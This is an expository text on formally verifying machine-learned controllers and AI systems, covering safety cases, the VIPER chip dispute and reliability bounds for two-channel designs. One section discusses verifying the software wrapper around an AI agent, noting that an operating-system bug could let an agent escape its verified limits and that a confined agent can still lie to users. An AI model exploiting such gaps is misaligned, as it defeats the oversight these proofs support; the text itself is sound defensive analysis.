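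This works because the vehicle has room to spare, which the braking car may not have. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 42 metres from an obstacle, when the monitor finds that the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 5. The car now needs about 67 metres to stop, so the warning comes too late. Engineers have to test a premise like this before the system relies on it, for instance with a brake test at the start of the trip.

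A monitor also can't detect every failure. Suppose the position sensor starts reporting every position 2 metres too high. This constant error cancels out when the monitor subtracts one reading from the next, so r stays within its limit and the monitor never raises an alarm. The controller steers towards −2 metres, where the sensor reads 0. With a disturbance of −0.1 in every step, a vehicle that starts in the centre moves to −1.1, −1.65, −1.925 and then −2.0625, which is outside the safe set. To catch this error, the vehicle needs a second way of measuring its position that doesn't fail for the same reason.

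### Cameras

People can at least write down the intended domain for a controller that reads distances and speeds, but nobody knows how to do this for one that reads camera images. A requirement might be "if the image shows a runway, the estimated position is correct to within one metre", but there is no accepted formula for the set of pixel values that show a runway. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method isn't easy to apply to computer vision for this reason.

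Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to require correct behaviour in a small region around each image in a training set. This gives the verifier a precise domain, but a real image may lie far outside all of these regions. Photographs of the same runway at noon and at dusk can differ in almost every pixel, and the certificate covers both only if each falls within one of these regions.

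Another approach replaces the camera with a generative network. Sydney Katz and co-authors did this in 2021 for an aircraft that uses camera images to steer along a runway. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that represent other variation, and returns an image. They connected it to the controller to form a combined network with only a few inputs, and proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway.

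The proof covers every image the generator can produce, so the generator becomes part of the plant's model. If the generator can't produce images of snow, the theorem doesn't cover snow. The verifier can add a margin by allowing every pixel to differ slightly from the generated image, but the recipient still needs evidence that real images fall within that margin.

Engineers can collect such evidence by sampling. If they take 3,000 independent photographs under operating conditions and all of them lie within the margin, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of images under those conditions lie outside it. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that still allows an average of 36 images an hour outside the margin. The 0.1% figure no longer applies if the conditions change. Changing the hardware can also matter. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a measured 6% difference in accuracy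 between platforms once camera noise and image processing are included.

A supplier can also treat the vision network as a sensor with a measured error rate and verify only the controller behind it. The proof for the crosswind car assumes that the position reading is never wrong by more than 0.25. If a camera provides the reading, that bound has to be estimated statistically, and the error may still exceed it on rare occasions. The proof about the controller stays the same, but the conclusion about the car holds only with some probability.

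### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed applying the same structure to AI systems in general. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, as they call it, has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

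For the lane-keeping vehicle, these are the equation for x, the condition |x| ≤ 2, and the program that proves the invariant. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, for which Dalrymple wrote the first thesis, follows this plan. Its two theses describe what the programme is meant to build, so they aren't evidence that a certificate for a general AI system exists.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, supports formal verification as one method among several but makes three objections to the larger claims for it. First, even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Second, if verification relies on a world model, someone has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what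 could go wrong. Third, using AI only to write verified software isn't a substitute for making general AI safe. Ordinary software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and people can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next.

The example for the second objection is a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists don't even know what all human DNA does, so nobody could write the world model.

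Andrew Dickson similarly argues that researchers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of how an AI system behaves in the physical world, and only for short periods. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules from which a proof could start. The proofs in differential dynamic logic that cover unlimited time don't contradict this, because they are about equations, and nobody has proved that a real car will follow its equations for years.

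Omohundro replied that engineers already build millions of bridges that stand for decades, using equations, material tables and design rules whose limits they know. A proof assistant could store these rules, and an AI system that designs a bridge could supply a proof that the design follows them. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. He also said the goals are more mundane than critics assume. They include software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets, but deciding which DNA is safe is not among the first applications. Omohundro and Tegmark think proof is necessary because a capable attacker looks for the rare cases that testing misses.

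A critic answered that design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably satisfy every rule and still build in a fault. The choice of model is also a problem. After a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024, Omohundro suggested that verified designs could reduce such risks. Another participant objected that a model at the level of a circuit diagram leaves out power supply failures, while a proof at the level of basic physics is impossible. Omohundro agreed that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but argued that engineers can bound the probability of failure and limit the damage.

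Much of this disagreement comes from people having different systems in mind. Engineers can test the premises about the lane-keeping vehicle in advance, a monitor can check many of them during operation, and a failure usually leaves time to react. The claim that a DNA sequence is harmless to every human has no comparable test short of exposing people to it, so a proof would rest on a premise about as uncertain as its conclusion. Omohundro's answer is most convincing for software and digital hardware, which people designed to follow a simple model. It is much weaker for biology and for an AI system that may affect the world in ways nobody listed.

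### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems over an unrestricted range of inputs can be sound, complete and fast, where "fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the network. A procedure can have any two of these properties. Marabou, for example, is sound and complete but can take exponential time, and a program that approves every system is complete and fast but not sound.

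The first part of the argument uses the result that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no procedure is sound, complete and fast unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The second part is that for AI systems that can carry out any computation, no procedure, however slow, is both sound and complete. Agarwal notes that this stronger result doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have limited context and precision.

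The second part is about evidence. Suppose a system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between these two values. A verifier that tests finitely many inputs may miss this interval, and then it has to give both systems the same verdict. It is unsound if it approves them, since the second system is misaligned, and incomplete if it rejects them, since the first is aligned.

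This proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by trying inputs. A program that can read θ needs only one comparison. Marabou and α,β-CROWN read all of a network's weights, so the second part limits testing but not certificates.

The first part applies to these tools, but it concerns the hardest cases and doesn't rule out a certificate for a particular network, especially one designed to be easy to verify. Omohundro similarly answers arguments from undecidability by arguing that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can choose which ones to build.

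Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to return at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bounds proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the square but failed for boxes covering 64% or more. These failures are weak evidence for a general limit, because interval bounds are the loosest common method and dividing the square into smaller boxes might have completed the proof. The property may also be false somewhere in the square, since the trained network was right at only 95% of the grid points used to test it.

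Agarwal's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the second theorem, is that a safety claim should state which of the three properties its method gives up, which inputs the guarantee covers, and what it doesn't cover. Agarwal adds that verifying a region is often easier than making sure it contains the inputs the system will actually receive.

### Proofs about the software around a language model

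A proof can cover the software around a model instead of the model itself. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a small program that carries out the actions an AI agent requests. They proved that, whatever the model requests, the program reads only files inside a permitted folder, uses only tools on an approved list, and stops after a fixed number of steps. This approach, like a run-time monitor that enforces a control envelope, needs no proof about the model.

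The theorem covers only the four kinds of action in the formal model, and it assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. A bug in the operating system that gives the agent direct access to files would break that assumption, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified program inside a sandbox. The theorem also doesn't cover what the model writes, so an agent that reads only permitted files and uses only approved tools can still give its user a false answer.

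## Using a certificate in a safety case

The developer of a system writes its safety case, and an independent *assessor* examines it. The case divides one broad claim into smaller ones until a test, a measurement or a proof can support each of them. A certificate supports one of these smaller claims.

For the braking car, the broad claim might be that it doesn't hit stationary obstacles on the roads it has permission to use. This depends on at least six other claims:

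1. The formal specification means the same by "not hitting an obstacle" as people do.
2. The car stays safe for unlimited time if every action comes from the control envelope.
3. The network chooses only actions from the envelope.
4. The program on board chooses the same actions as the network file.
5. The sensors, brakes and road match the proof's assumptions.
6. If the car leaves the certified range, a fallback keeps it safe.

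The KeYmaera X proof supports claim 2, and the network's certificate supports claim 3. The other claims need different evidence, such as brake tests and replays of recorded drives.

Suppose the assessor gives each of the six claims a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong could then be as high as 30%. If a checked certificate reduces the doubt about claim 3 to 0.1%, that upper limit falls only to 25.1%. A second proof of claim 3 could lower it by at most another 0.1 percentage points, so a day of brake tests might help more.

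The list also shows what the developer has to redo after a change. Retraining affects claims 3 and 4, a new compiler affects claim 4, and a different set of tyres affects claim 5.

### What each kind of result permits

| Result | What the assessor may claim | What the assessor may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| A bare verdict, such as UNSAT without a certificate | This version of the tool reported no violation for this network file and specification. | That no violation exists, unless other evidence shows that the tool is sound |
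| A checked certificate, read as a truth claim | The stated proposition is true, provided that the trusted base is correct. | A method for finding anything the proposition says exists, or any fact about inputs outside the domain |
| A constructive proof from which someone has extracted an action, a bound or a monitor | The proposition is true, and this program or number is an instance of what it asserts, again provided that the trusted base is correct. | That the program finishes in time, or that it is the program running on board |

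None of these results allows the assessor to infer that the physical car follows the equations.

The constructive reading adds nothing to claim 3, because the network already supplies the actions. It can matter for claim 6, which needs a fallback. A theorem showing only that some safe action exists gives the assessor no specific action to test, but if the proof supplies the action "brake fully", the assessor can check how quickly the brakes respond and whether they still work after a power failure.

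Explicit bounds can help in the same way. A proof that the car eventually stops isn't enough to determine how large its emergency battery has to be. If the proof shows that the car stops within v/B seconds, the assessor can calculate a stopping time of 4 seconds from 20 m/s and compare that with the battery's capacity. The assessor should ask for the explicit action or bound rather than for a proof in constructive logic, because a classical proof that states either one is just as useful.

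### VIPER, a chip sold as proved

In the late 1980s, British companies sold a microprocessor called VIPER, claiming that its design had been proved correct. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott had designed it at a Ministry of Defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, for systems in which a computer error could kill people. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* that they wanted to prove that the detailed circuit design correctly implemented a specification of what each instruction does. A direct proof was too difficult at the time, so they planned a chain of proofs linking four descriptions of the chip, from the most abstract (A) to the most detailed (D).

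| Link | Evidence in 1989 |
|---|---|
| Specification of the instructions (A) to the steps within each instruction (B) | A complete machine-checked proof with more than a million inferences |
| Specification (A) to a diagram of the chip's main components (C) | An unfinished proof with more than 7 million inferences |
| Component diagram (C) to the logic gates (D) | Simulation and case-by-case checking |
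| Logic gates (D) to the physical chip | Testing, since no proof can cover this link |

Even the complete proof covers less than its length suggests. Avra Cohn, who carried it out at the University of Cambridge, explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that both descriptions use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof never examines how the chip adds or subtracts. The specification also leaves out resets and the chip's response when its memory takes too long to answer. Brock and Hunt (1991) note in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, a review for NASA, that the specification of addition never mentions signed numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that a program adds two signed numbers correctly.

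By May 1988 Cohn had concluded that finishing the second proof would take much more work. Advertisements were already promising a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Charter Technologies, a small firm that sold VIPER software under licence from the Ministry, later said it hadn't seen Cohn's 1988 report until mid-1989.

VIPER's first commercial customer was Teknis, an Australian firm building a control system for railway crossings. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) forwards a *Computer Weekly* article in which Teknis threatened to sue for misrepresentation. The Ministry told the magazine that the matter was one of "interpretation of the words".

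In January 1991 Charter took the Ministry to the High Court. One of its allegations was that the Ministry had misrepresented VIPER by calling the design proved, and the Ministry contested this. In May the defence minister Kenneth Carlisle told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about how far VIPER could be called "proved", but that nobody had found an error in its design (Hansard, 1991). Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

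Cohn had found errors in descriptions A and B, though the chips didn't appear to share them. Carlisle's statement fits this only if "design" means the circuits, not the specification. MacKenzie also reports no bug in the chips, whose design had received an unusual amount of checking. The dispute was therefore about whether this checking amounted to a proof.

MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, distinguishes two ideas of proof. Logicians tend to mean a formal derivation, in which every step follows an explicit rule, while mathematicians usually mean a rigorous argument. VIPER had no formal derivation from the specification to the gates. One could reply that most of mathematics doesn't have one either, but this is only a partial defence. A rigorous argument also has to cover every case, and Brock and Hunt found no proof that the simulation did. (Both sides could have agreed on all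 of this whether they preferred classical or constructive logic.)

An accurate advertisement in 1989 could have read:

A machine-checked proof shows that the steps within each VIPER instruction produce the result that the chip's formal specification requires. The proof doesn't cover the arithmetic. The designers have used systematic simulation to check the logic gates against a diagram of the chip's components, but the proof that this diagram meets the specification is unfinished. The specification omits resets and memory time-outs.

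Cohn advises anyone who calls a system "verified" to state the level of detail, the behaviour left out and the working assumptions. For a learned controller, "verified" might become "verified as an ONNX file, in exact arithmetic, for speeds up to 30 m/s".

### From a proof to a failure probability

Safety targets are often numerical, such as at most one failure in 100,000 demands, where a *demand* is an event that requires the system to act. A proof has no failure rate, so an assessor needs another way to include it in the calculation.

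The problem came up in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of them were correct. The target for this system was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

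As with two proof checkers, an assessor can't just multiply the two systems' failure probabilities, here because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on 10% of the hard demands, independently of the other system, and never on the rest. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of one in 1,000,000, but the actual rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

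Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, therefore use a different number for the simple system. They call a system, or *channel*, "perfect" if it never suffers a critical failure, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. In outline, the argument is as follows:

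1. The whole system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system then fails exactly when B is imperfect and A fails.
4. For someone who knows pA, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A fails on this demand. The probability of both is therefore pA × pB.

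Multiplication works here because whether B is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next. By contrast, learning that B has *failed* on a demand suggests that the demand is hard, which makes A more likely to fail too.

If channel A fails on a demand with probability pA = 10⁻³ and channel B has probability pB = 10⁻² of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 10⁻⁵. This bound averages over a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect and the system fails on up to one demand in 1,000. If 10,000 cars use the same monitor as channel B, there is a 1% chance that all of them have an imperfect monitor, rather than about 100 cars having one.

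### A learned controller with a verified monitor

In the braking car, the network is channel A, and the run-time monitor with its fallback of full braking is channel B. A demand is an encounter with an obstacle. The bound applies under these conditions:

- Either channel can bring the car to a safe state without the other. *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* lists a guaranteed safe state among the model's requirements. A stopped car may be safe on a quiet road but not on a motorway.
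- Little extra machinery connects the two channels, because a fault in it could disable both.
- The estimate of pA comes from the kinds of encounter that the car will meet in use.
- "Perfect" refers to the critical failures themselves, so a monitor that correctly implements a wrong rule is imperfect.
- The assessor accounts for hardware failures separately.

The assessor can use tests to estimate pA. The second highway network of Prebet and colleagues passed all 1,000 sampled runs, which supports, with 95% confidence, a failure probability of at most 0.3% in traffic like that in the tests.

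The evidence for a small pB includes a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. The proof reduces only some of the doubts. Suppose the assessor assigns a 0.6% chance that the braking rule or the plant's equations are wrong, a 0.3% chance that the running code differs from the proved formula, and a 0.1% chance that the proof is faulty. Then pB is at most 1%, and a better proof could lower that bound only to 0.9%.

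The network and the monitor usually share a distance sensor. If it overestimates the distance to obstacles, both channels may fail together. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident in which an Airbus A330 had a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data and no backup software of a different design. Such a flaw makes the monitor imperfect and the network more likely to fail, so an assessor can no longer estimate pA and pB separately.

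One way to handle this is to add a third number, C, for the probability that a shared flaw makes both channels useless. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) · pA · pB.

With C = 10⁻⁴ and the earlier values for pA and pB, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the original bound. Almost all of it comes from the shared flaw, so a second sensor of a different type would help more than a better network or monitor.

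The product also covers only failures to act. A monitor that brakes when there is no obstacle can cause a rear-end collision, and the developer has to estimate the rate of such events separately.

### Objections to a probability of perfection

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's uncertainty about one is usually related to their uncertainty about the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, accept that the product bound does not resolve this problem. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood braking well, with pA = 0.0002 and pB = 0.002, or badly, with pA = 0.0018 and pB = 0.018. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the product is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻⁵.

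In a much worse case, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that both channels are useless, and otherwise A never fails. With a suitable value of pB in those other cases, the averages are again 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the system fails with probability 10⁻³, so the monitor contributes nothing. An assessor who knows only the two averages can't rule this out. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, continue the search for conservative bounds in such situations.

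A 1% chance of imperfection is also hard to interpret for a single program, which either has a critical fault or doesn't. Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating the program as a random selection from all the programs the same development process could have produced. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* draws evidence from the operating record of earlier, similar systems. With this approach, about 300 comparable monitors without a fault would support an upper limit of 1% on the chance of imperfection, with 95% confidence. Few developers have built that many, and years without a failure don't show that a monitor is perfect.

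Perfection is also a very strict standard. A monitor that fails once in 10¹⁵ demands is imperfect, even though that rate is negligible for any fleet. Zhao and colleagues therefore work with a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is so small that it makes no practical difference.

These objections apply most strongly to the exact value of pB. The calculation's structure is easier to defend, because it makes the assessor state each doubt and shows which one dominates. A safety case could therefore give the result for several values, such as pB = 1%, 5% and 20%, and explain which evidence supports the choice of values.

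### What the rules ask for

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DO-333, also called ED-216 | Formal methods for aircraft software | In use since 2011 |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Machine learning in aviation | Guidance from March 2024, not binding |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Trustworthiness of AI in aviation | Proposal from November 2025, with comments until February 2026 |
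| ARP6983, also called ED-324 | Developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning | Joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, still a draft in late 2025 |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards in road vehicles from electrical and electronic faults | Second edition from 2018, with a third in preparation |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles that occur without a fault | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a specification, not a full international standard |
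| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition from 2023, voluntary |

DO-333 supplements DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft. It allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if they use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify that the method never accepts a false property, and state and justify every assumption. They still have to test the program on the computer that will run it. They also normally have to *qualify* any tool whose output they rely on without checking, which means showing that the tool is fit for its purpose. If an independent checker confirms every certificate, they can probably concentrate on qualifying the checker instead of the much larger verifier.

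DO-333 doesn't solve the problem of learned software, because DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to written requirements, and nobody can trace a single weight in a network to a requirement. The concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks applicants instead to define the system's operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and show that the trained model performs well and stably on new inputs. Formal methods are one possible source of evidence for stability. The paper covers systems that assist or work with people, not fully autonomous ones. The joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, should give developers a common process for producing such evidence.

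For road vehicles, ISO 26262 requires a safety case and recommends formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four risk levels. It mainly addresses faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when every component works as designed, such as a network braking too late. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components, including an argument, backed by evidence, that the component is safe enough for its role in the vehicle.

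None of these documents treats a proof as sufficient on its own. Several are likely to change, so a supplier who claims compliance with one should name the edition and its date.

### A model statement for the braking controller

Suppose that a developer has proved the braking envelope in KeYmaera X, and that a verified checker has accepted a certificate for the network. The developer could then make this claim:

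> For every speed v from 0 to 30 m/s and every distance d from v²/10 to 200 metres, the network in the named file scores every action that the envelope forbids at least 0.001 below its highest-scoring action. Under the seven assumptions listed with this claim, a car that starts in this range never hits the obstacle, however long it drives. The claim doesn't cover moving obstacles, collisions from behind or injuries from hard braking.

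| | Assumption | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The obstacle is straight ahead and doesn't move. | Limits on where the car may drive, and a separate system for moving objects |
| 2 | Braking, coasting and accelerating change the speed by exactly −5, 0 and +2 m/s² (a stopped car stands still until it accelerates). | Tests on the roads and in the weather that the use allows |
| 3 | The software makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds, and each action takes effect at once. | Timing measurements on the car |
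| 4 | The distance reported to the network is never too long, and the speed is never too low. | Sensor tests, with a safety margin built into the reported values |
| 5 | If the reported values lie outside the certified range, the software brakes fully. | A proof or review of this code, and tests |
| 6 | Rounding changes the difference between two scores by less than 0.001. | A calculated error bound for the on-board program, and replays of recorded drives |
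| 7 | The checker, KeYmaera X and the program that translated the network into constraints are correct. | Their versions, lists of known bugs, and a second checker |

A brochure could shorten this to "proved not to hit stationary obstacles if the brakes, sensors and software meet the listed assumptions", but shortening it further to "proved safe" would repeat the mistake of the VIPER advertisements.

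Writing out the assumptions also reveals problems with them. No real car can meet assumption 2, because brakes vary with temperature and drag slows a coasting car. The developer should therefore prove the envelope again for a car that brakes at 5 m/s² *or more*, doesn't speed up while coasting, and accelerates at 2 m/s² *or less*. The distances in the braking rule stay the same, because a car with a lower acceleration never uses more of its spare distance. The network's specification doesn't change either, so its certificate remains valid.

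Assumption 3 is harder to repair. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, a car at 20 m/s travels another 4 metres before it starts to slow down. The envelope then has to require more distance for every action, including braking. That changes the network's specification, so the developer needs a new certificate and may have to retrain the network to get one.
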